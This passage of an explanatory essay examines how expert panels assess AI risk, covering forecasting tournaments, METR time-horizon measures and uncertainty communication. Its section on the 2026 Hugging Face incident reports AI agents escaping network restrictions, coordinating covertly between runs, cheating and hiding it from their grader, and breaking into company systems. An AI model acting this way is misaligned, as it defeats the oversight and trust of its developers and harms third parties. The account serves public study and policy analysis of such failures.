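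Cooke has an interest in the result, and the comparison in 49 studies uses his own scoring rule. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier, weaker comparison, which favoured Cooke's method over equal weights in 44 of 45 cases but tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. A computer simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) used a different score and new questions. The version of the method that chooses its cut-off to get the best score put nearly all the weight on one or two of eight experts, and did little or no better than equal weights. A version without that step reduced the error score by 13 to 19 per cent.

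Jonathan Bamber, a British glaciologist, used the method with Cooke and others to estimate how much the ice sheets might add to sea level, a question the IPCC had left out of its 2007 range. Their study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, according to Cooke and colleagues.

| Warming by 2100 | Middle estimate of rise from ice sheets | 5% chance of more than |
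|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

In the hotter case, the total sea-level rise, including the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers, had about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding two metres. The IPCC drew partly on this study for the worst case in its 2021 report. Nobody will know until 2100 whether the estimates were good.

Cooke's method would be harder to use for AI. Colson and Cooke say expert judgment suits quantities that people could measure in principle, such as a new chemical's toxicity to humans, in fields with related measurements. They also warn that perhaps nobody can predict well when the outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. An AI expert could answer calibration questions about next year's benchmark scores, but the questions would be useful only if people who predict benchmarks well also judge the risk of catastrophe well.

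### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to find out whether they do by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

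Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because it could not wait until 2100 to pay for long-term forecasts, it rewarded participants for how well they predicted each other's answers. Rose Hadshar gives the median answers about AI in a summary written with the institute.

| By 2100, AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
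|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| A fall in the human population to below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly changed these views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence for their existing opinions, and felt freer to do so when no result would embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

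The format probably contributed too. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), participants complained of slow written exchanges with largely anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

A second attempt removed some of these obstacles. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of the worried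 participants who lowered their estimates cited politicians' new interest in AI, a development outside the project.

The two sides started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group pointed out that when humans arrived on a continent, many of its large animals died out. The two sides were closer on the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

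Participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would show that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. A panel is therefore unlikely to reach agreement on this subject within a few years, even if its members argue in good faith.

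The tournament's experts were not a random sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI. The superforecasters also know one another and discuss forecasts, so neither group's median comes from fully independent judges.

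### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than actually occurred.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
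| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, but they too gave most of these outcomes a probability of a quarter or less. The same general progress in language models led to all four results, so the low forecasts reflect one shared error rather than four separate ones, and a larger panel would not have corrected it.

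The experts and the superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the existing trend.

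People have also expected too much of AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. These predictions came from individuals rather than a panel, but they are a reason not to move every forecast earlier just because recent ones were too slow.

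The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about risk in 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. A panel that weighted its members by their record on benchmarks, as Cooke's method suggests, would so far have no evidence that this improved its estimates of catastrophe.

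More of the questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts put it at 9 per cent. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results, it was also planning to have a panel of experts forecast AI progress repeatedly, so that others could follow how their views changed.

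### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these probabilities. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as an astronomer calculates the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of smaller ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to use their own judgment, which a government has reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

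Narayanan and Kapoor then show that a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of how well they predict rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two would have nearly identical scores, because their forecasts differ only on the rarest events, and by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

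Combining many forecasts does not solve this if the forecasters share a bias. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds (such as one in a million) instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction about a millionfold. One of its staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this.

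In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and, before that, at the institute. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a claim about an unprecedented event. She argued that numbers show what would change someone's mind, and that tracking them shows how opinion responds to events.

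Numerical estimates also let readers find mistakes that words such as "negligible" and "more concerned" would hide, as one of her own examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1 per cent chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to black out the United States for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000 if that happened. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching a risk of one in 1,000 already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claims.

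Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also gives numbers mainly so that others can disagree with him usefully. He breaks the danger into steps. The first four are that advanced AI agents become possible (65 per cent), that people have strong reasons to use them (80 per cent), that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40 per cent), and that some then seek power in very harmful ways (65 per cent). Multiplying these gives about 14 per cent. A critic who accepts the other figures but puts the third at 10 per cent gets about 3 per cent, and the two then know which step to argue about. Carlsmith's overall estimate, the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, is much less stable. He raised it from about 5 per cent to over 10 per cent within little more than a year. He also warns that splitting an argument into more steps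 tends to push the final probability down.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers another defence, which predates the objection. It compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers warned of a disaster in 1986 without large trials to support them. Officials deciding whether to launch had to rely on rough and disputed judgments. That is true, but the engineers had physical evidence about the part that failed, and forecasters of extinction by AI have nothing comparable.

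Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat the median of such forecasts as a measurement, but that does not justify leaving the forecasts out. A panel could publish each member's estimate, made before discussion, with the member's reasons and the evidence that would change it. Ministers would then see that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They might also learn that some of this disagreement matters less than it seems, since one sceptic in the 2023 project thought a 1 per cent risk and a 25 per cent risk called for the same response.

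## Can an assessment keep pace with the technology?

A panel's report can record its members' disagreements faithfully and still describe models that few people use by the time ministers read it. The United Nations describes its panel as "designed to move with the technology". That takes more than publishing often, because some findings about AI go out of date within months while others hold for years.

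### How old is the evidence?

The first full International AI Safety Report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024 and was published on 29 January 2025, less than eight weeks later. That was quick by the IPCC's standards, but Bengio still had to add a note about an important development after the cutoff. In late December, OpenAI announced early results from o3, a model that did much better than earlier ones on hard tests of programming and abstract reasoning.

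| Assessment | Latest evidence | Published | Next full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, physical science | 31 January 2021 | August 2021 | None yet |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | Late 2025 | 3 February 2026 | None yet |
| UN panel, preliminary report | Spring 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Due May 2027 |
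| UN panel, first thematic brief | 26 August 2026 or later | 21 September 2026 | – |

IPBES works more slowly than any of these, and its three-year global assessment of May 2019 has had no successor.

Governments also keep using a report until the next one replaces it. A minister who consulted the first AI report in January 2026 was relying on evidence more than a year old. The IPCC's evidence on physical science is now more than five years old, but this matters less because the physics has not changed.

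### How far does AI move during a delay?

METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how quickly they are improving. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is roughly six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months.

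The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at about seven months since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. According to the journalist Le Poidevin, the UN panel's preliminary report gives a range of four to seven months.

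If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a delay of d months. With a four-month doubling time, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) during a three-month delay and 8 (2^(12/4)) during a one-year delay.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 89 days | 2 times | 17 times |

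A factor of eight means that the newest models can complete tasks about eight times as long as those in the report could, with a 50% chance of success, if the tasks resemble METR's. It does not mean that the newest models are eight times as capable or as dangerous, or that seven-eighths of the report is wrong. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that testers can mark, whereas much office work has neither. A model that fails half the time may also be useless to a hospital but good enough for a criminal who can try again.

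METR is also running out of tasks that the best models fail, and it needs enough of these to find the task length at which a model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives this length, the model's time horizon, only as "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Until METR adds them, its measure cannot show whether the best models are improving faster or more slowly than before.

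The doubling time is one of the developer-linked figures that Tucker and colleagues complained about in the UN panel's report. METR is not a developer, but it needs developers to give it access to their unreleased models. A small change in the doubling time also makes a large difference to a forecast, which is the bigger difficulty for a panel. According to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report used a seven-month doubling time to project that AI could handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Three years at that rate is about five doublings. With a four-month doubling time, five doublings would take less than two years, and AI would reach the level forecast for 2030 in 2028.

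### Which findings last?

The table compares five statements from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report with later evidence, as one way to see how quickly an AI assessment ages.

| Statement in January 2025 | What later evidence shows | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot yet plan and carry out cyberattacks on its own | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without a person directing the steps | Out of date |
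| AI cannot yet complete programming or research projects of several days on its own | METR has measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, but only at even odds | Partly out of date |
| The effect on jobs will "likely be profound" | Early signs of harm to some junior jobs, but no settled picture | Unresolved |
| No method reliably prevents unsafe outputs | Nobody knows whether current safeguards will work on more capable systems | Holds |
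| Developers understand little about how their models work | Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do | Holds |

The statement about jobs appears in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, which also reports a warning that many people could lose their current jobs and says many economists think new jobs could make up for the losses. A year later, Bengio's team still thought it was too early for a definitive assessment, though junior writing and translation jobs seemed most at risk. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* describes this and the 2026 findings behind the last two rows. It also quotes the team as saying that, for most risks, data on how common and severe AI's harms are remain limited.

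The two statements that went out of date both claimed that AI could not yet do something. The two that held were about weak safeguards and poor understanding. Five statements chosen by hand cannot prove a rule, and statements about ignorance are easier to keep right, since "no method is reliable" would still be true after a good deal of progress in safety research. But the pattern is to be expected when companies spend heavily on capabilities and researchers learn more slowly how models work. Officials reading an older report can therefore take its claims about what AI cannot yet do as describing AI at the time of publication, and treat its warnings about missing evidence as current until someone supplies that evidence.

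Benchmark scores go out of date fastest. The UN panel reported in July that scores on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had risen from 19 to 88 per cent in one year (Phillips, 2026, *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the test's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, the institute that runs the test, had declared that tier too easy to be informative (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The panel's more general point, that scores were rising sharply, was still true.

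### The Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first attempt to publish quickly was about the break-in at Hugging Face. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated the system that marked their answers, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

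Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and a few days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. Over the following weeks, it came to see the intrusion as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

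The apparent purpose of the attack also changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written soon after OpenAI's announcement, reports that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. By the end of August, investigators had found that the attack was part of a wider effort to learn how to exploit the marking system, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). A panel that published in July would probably have given governments the wrong motive for the attack.

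OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, they found that about 1,200 agents had worked together and shared tricks on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. Those agents found a way to get a passing mark, but then acted as though the marking system would fail them for cheating, which it would not have done, and tried to hide their actions.

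The investigators had little time and limited access. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could read the agents' logs only there. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that they did not discover how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. OpenAI also limited the period they could study. Wijk and colleagues give this period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the final week, from 7 July. Either way, the period excluded most of May and June, and everything after the attack.

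OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought that the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face. The outside team did not get to examine that break-in fully, so the UN panel had to rely mainly on the company responsible for information about what may be the most important part of the incident.

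### What the panel published in September

The panel released its brief on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 26 days after the outside investigation. Its main argument starts by distinguishing two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a mistake, and developers can often fix that by making the system more competent. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, greater competence can make matters worse, because the system gets better at finding loopholes and hiding what it does. In passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel put the Hugging Face incident in the second category.

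Bengio said at the launch that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping the incident did not show that people would keep control of more capable agents. It noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It also described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with failures, but did not recommend that governments copy them.

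The evidence for the first part is fairly good. Both the companies' disclosures and the outside investigation report that the agents acted together against their developers' intentions. Some evidence also suggests that the behaviour was not unique to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions. Like other incident records, this count does not show the rate at which such incidents occur.

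There is weaker evidence for the claim in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel considered basic cybersecurity practices to have been neglected. If those practices would have stopped the agents, the incident does not show that they no longer work. It also does not show whether they would stop more capable agents.

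Panel members took a more cautious tone at the launch event. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and Joëlle Barral warned that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The brief was also more open about disagreement than the July report. The panel acknowledged in it that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others consider it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

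Tucker and colleagues mainly objected that the panel treated corporate negligence as a technical puzzle, and also asked why it had chosen this incident. The panel could reasonably have answered that few AI incidents come with disclosures from two companies and an outside investigation. But choosing incidents on that basis means governments will hear most about the failures that companies agree to disclose, and a company that keeps outsiders away may never be the subject of a brief.

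Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the panel described the agents. The panel noted that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, yet it wrote elsewhere that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues are right that this goes beyond the evidence, because an agent's messages can help predict what it will do next without showing that it was willing to do anything. They also argued that such messages reflect only what is plausible given the training data, but that does not make the messages useless to an investigator. If an agent writes that it will run an experiment and then runs it, the message correctly indicated what the agent would do, regardless of what produced it.

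Their third objection was that the panel gave too little attention to legal liability, which would give companies a reason to prevent harm without anyone having to settle what AI might do in future. The panel did discuss liability, and pointed out that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care and who pays for losses too large for one firm. Those difficulties are real for a future catastrophe but much smaller for the Hugging Face break-in, where the company that ran the agents is known.

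### Speed and review

The panel honestly labelled the brief an "advance unedited version". An editor might well have caught the sentence about willing agents. The panel promised to post updates on the same page and list earlier versions below, which would let readers see what it had corrected. By 30 September the page still had only the first version, and the panel had published no other brief.

Corrections do not reach everyone who read the first version, though, and few of those who read news coverage in September will notice if the panel later softens a sentence. In the press release, the panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security, but Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a claim that governments must no longer treat AI safety as merely a matter for companies. It also reported that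 the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology, although the panel had made no recommendations.

Waiting would also have had a drawback, because world leaders were in New York that week for the General Assembly and the Security Council was about to hear from the head of OpenAI. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Such an investigation could have told the panel much more about why the agents behaved as they did, but it might have taken many months and needed OpenAI's consent. The facts already available were enough for a minister deciding in September whether companies should have to report such incidents, but not for deciding how companies should train their next models.

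A panel could therefore publish in two stages. The first document would set out what happened, who established it and what remains in dispute. Two or three outside reviewers could check it within two weeks. The second document, on causes and wider lessons, would come out later, after a slower review. In September the panel covered both in one brief, and the part about causes attracted most of the criticism.

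Bengio's other team has tried something similar by keeping its interim reports narrow. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered only technical safeguards and risk management, and the government nominees on the advisory panel gave technical feedback on it. Reviewers can read a short report on one subject much faster than a 220-page volume. But officials then have to combine several documents to get the current findings, and may not know which parts of the main report an update has replaced.

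Medicine keeps some advice current through "living" guidelines, each a single document that experts revise whenever important evidence arrives. The World Health Organization used one for Covid-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against remdesivir, an antiviral, but in April 2022, after new trials, it recommended the drug for some high-risk patients. Later that year it advised against two antibody treatments it had previously supported, because the virus had changed and laboratory tests suggested they no longer worked. The antibody case is closer to the problem with AI, where new models can make old findings wrong even if the original research was sound.

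A living guideline needs a permanent staff and a steady supply of good studies. AI panels rarely have large randomised trials like those the World Health Organization worked from. Constantly revising a whole AI assessment would also be wasteful, because the findings on weak safeguards and missing evidence barely changed in a year. A panel could instead keep a live page for the findings that go out of date quickly, with the model and test date beside each one, and leave the rest to the annual report.

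### Could AI do the reading?

AI tools could speed up finding and reading the research, which is the slowest part of the work. Climate scientists have already tried this. For *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, Callaghan and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on hand-sorted abstracts, then used it to search for studies of observed climate impacts. It found about 102,000, far more than any team of authors could read.

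Two of their results should make assessors careful. Their estimate of the number of relevant studies had an uncertainty range of about 65,000 to 164,000, because the model's judgments about which studies to include were often uncertain. Strong evidence linking impacts to climate change was also twice as common for rich countries as for poor ones. A faster search can't fix that imbalance because it only finds existing research, and a summary of the results may make places with few studies look unaffected.

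Summarising is riskier than searching, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. The investigators didn't have time to read all of the more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they used AI models to analyse them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The team did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected it, Mother Jones reports.

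An assessment body would face a milder form of the same problem. A model that summarises a company's safety report may repeat the company's explanation too readily, and a similar model that checks the summary may make the same mistake. Letting a company's product select which criticisms of that company a panel reads is also a conflict of interest.

The safest way to use AI is to let it propose studies and have people check a random sample of those it left out. Suppose it rejects 100,000 papers as irrelevant, and experts read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none that should have been included. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the rejected papers should have been included. That could still be 1,000 papers, which may not matter for a finding that hundreds of studies support. But if only three good studies exist on a rare danger,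 the panel would need experts who already know where to look.

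## Do governments understand and use what assessments say?

Officials can misunderstand a report even when it is accurate and up to date. The IPCC tries to prevent this by tying words such as "very likely" to fixed probabilities. But psychologists have found in tests that most readers do not interpret the words as those probabilities.

### How people read the IPCC's probability words

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded so that the main terms came up equally often. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and gave the lowest and highest values they thought the authors would accept.

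The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could also click to see the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two saw a numerical range printed beside each term, which was the IPCC's own range for one group and a narrower range within it for the other. The table below combines the four groups into two, according to whether they saw printed ranges.

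| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

People interpreted the four IPCC terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC defines them. A quarter of people put "very likely" below 70 per cent, and without numbers the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the numbers reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 per cent. The table of definitions helped less. When it was one click away, about 14 per cent of the ranges people gave for the four terms fitted entirely inside the IPCC's, compared with 6 per cent without it.

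The team then repeated the experiment with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27 per cent of readers understood the terms as the IPCC intended when they saw only words, and 40 per cent when they also saw numbers. Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Lost in translation?*, a separate comparison, found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed more from the official ranges than British readers' did.

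Surprisingly, 60 per cent of people misjudged a probability printed in front of them. Budescu's explanation is that some readers gave their own opinion of the claim when asked only what its authors meant. If so, the experiment measured disbelief as well as misunderstanding, and clearer wording can correct only the misunderstanding.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to write an IPCC summary, saw no need for change. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. But someone who misreads "very likely" as 70 per cent has no reason to object, because the sentence still makes sense to them.

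Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, went further and asked the IPCC to redraw its ranges to match ordinary usage, so that "likely" might mean 60 to 85 per cent. When his team based new ranges on how Americans used the words, about 40 per cent of British and Australian interpretations matched them, compared with 26 per cent for the official ranges. Some of that gain may come from widening the narrowest ranges, which makes them easier to match. New definitions would also make it harder to compare findings with those in earlier reports. Printing the existing numbers in the sentence avoids both problems.

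The two AI bodies have no official numerical ranges for terms such as "likely", but they could still give a number wherever their members have grounds for one. Readers tend to interpret these terms as closer to even odds than intended. If a report called a catastrophe "very unlikely", they might think it had one chance in three of happening, and if it said fraud would "very likely" increase, they might think that only somewhat probable.

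### Do officials do better?

Most people in these experiments were not policymakers, so Ravindranath had a fair point about who had taken part. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. The researchers asked them how likely various amounts of warming by 2100 were. They then described a particular path of emissions, showed what the main climate models projected for it, and asked again.

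Only 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly. Another 61 per cent moved towards them, and 18 per cent did not change any of their answers. On average, they gave the models less weight than their own earlier opinions. A comparison group of 140 business students began with similar views but moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did.

Bosetti and colleagues think the rational response for anyone without special knowledge of the models is to adopt the forecast. But some negotiators may have doubted that countries would follow the emissions path, and answered based on politics instead of physics. Others may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position, even in a survey. The negotiators were also not very comfortable with probabilities, and only 18 per cent gave first answers that added up to 100 per cent.

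Policymakers shifted their views further when the chart of forecasts showed a dot for each model as well as the overall range, but this had no clear effect on the students. A panel that wants to know whether ministers will understand a chart therefore has to test it on officials.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some scientists leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested that fear. In the first, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave a single figure, another added a numerical range, and a third instead added that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

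| Version | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range barely reduced trust in the number, while the vague statement reduced it by a whole point. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. People's opinions on immigration affected how much they believed a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it.

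The team also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others saw the same figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Adding the range made the number seem less certain, as it should, without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for Covid-19 figures in a survey of 10,519 people. Trust in the number may have fallen slightly, but trust in the source did not.

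Older results were less encouraging. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which about a third of people thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. All of this research also concerns measured quantities, so it does not show how people react when experts' estimates about a future catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred. But it gives AI panels good reason to print ranges where they have them, and to be wary of saying only that something is uncertain.

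### BSE: how a warning lost its second half

In 1988 the British government asked Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that vets had identified in cattle two years before. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. The European Environment Agency quotes a senior agriculture official admitting this to colleagues early that year.

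The working party reported in February 1989. It expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without apparent harm to people. It thought BSE was most unlikely to endanger human health, but warned that if this judgment was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

Ministers and officials kept repeating the first part. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. The government told people that beef was safe to eat until 20 March 1996, when the health secretary announced that ten young people had contracted a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, probably from exposure to BSE. By September 2000 there were more than 80 cases of the new form.

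A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips took nearly three years and filled 16 volumes, all of which mention the Southwood report (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024). The inquiry found that the government had not lied. Officials had not hidden new findings that cast doubt on the comparison between BSE and scrapie, but they never told the public that infection now seemed more likely than it had in 1989. They cited the working party's provisional opinion as settled science, and its warning was forgotten.

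They also left out the conditions. Beef was safe if slaughterhouses removed the brain, spinal cord and other risky parts. The law required this from late 1989, but inspectors later found that some slaughterhouses did not comply. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) explains that statements without this condition gave people the impression "not merely that beef was safe but that BSE was not transmissible". It considers that impression a significant reason the public felt betrayed in 1996.

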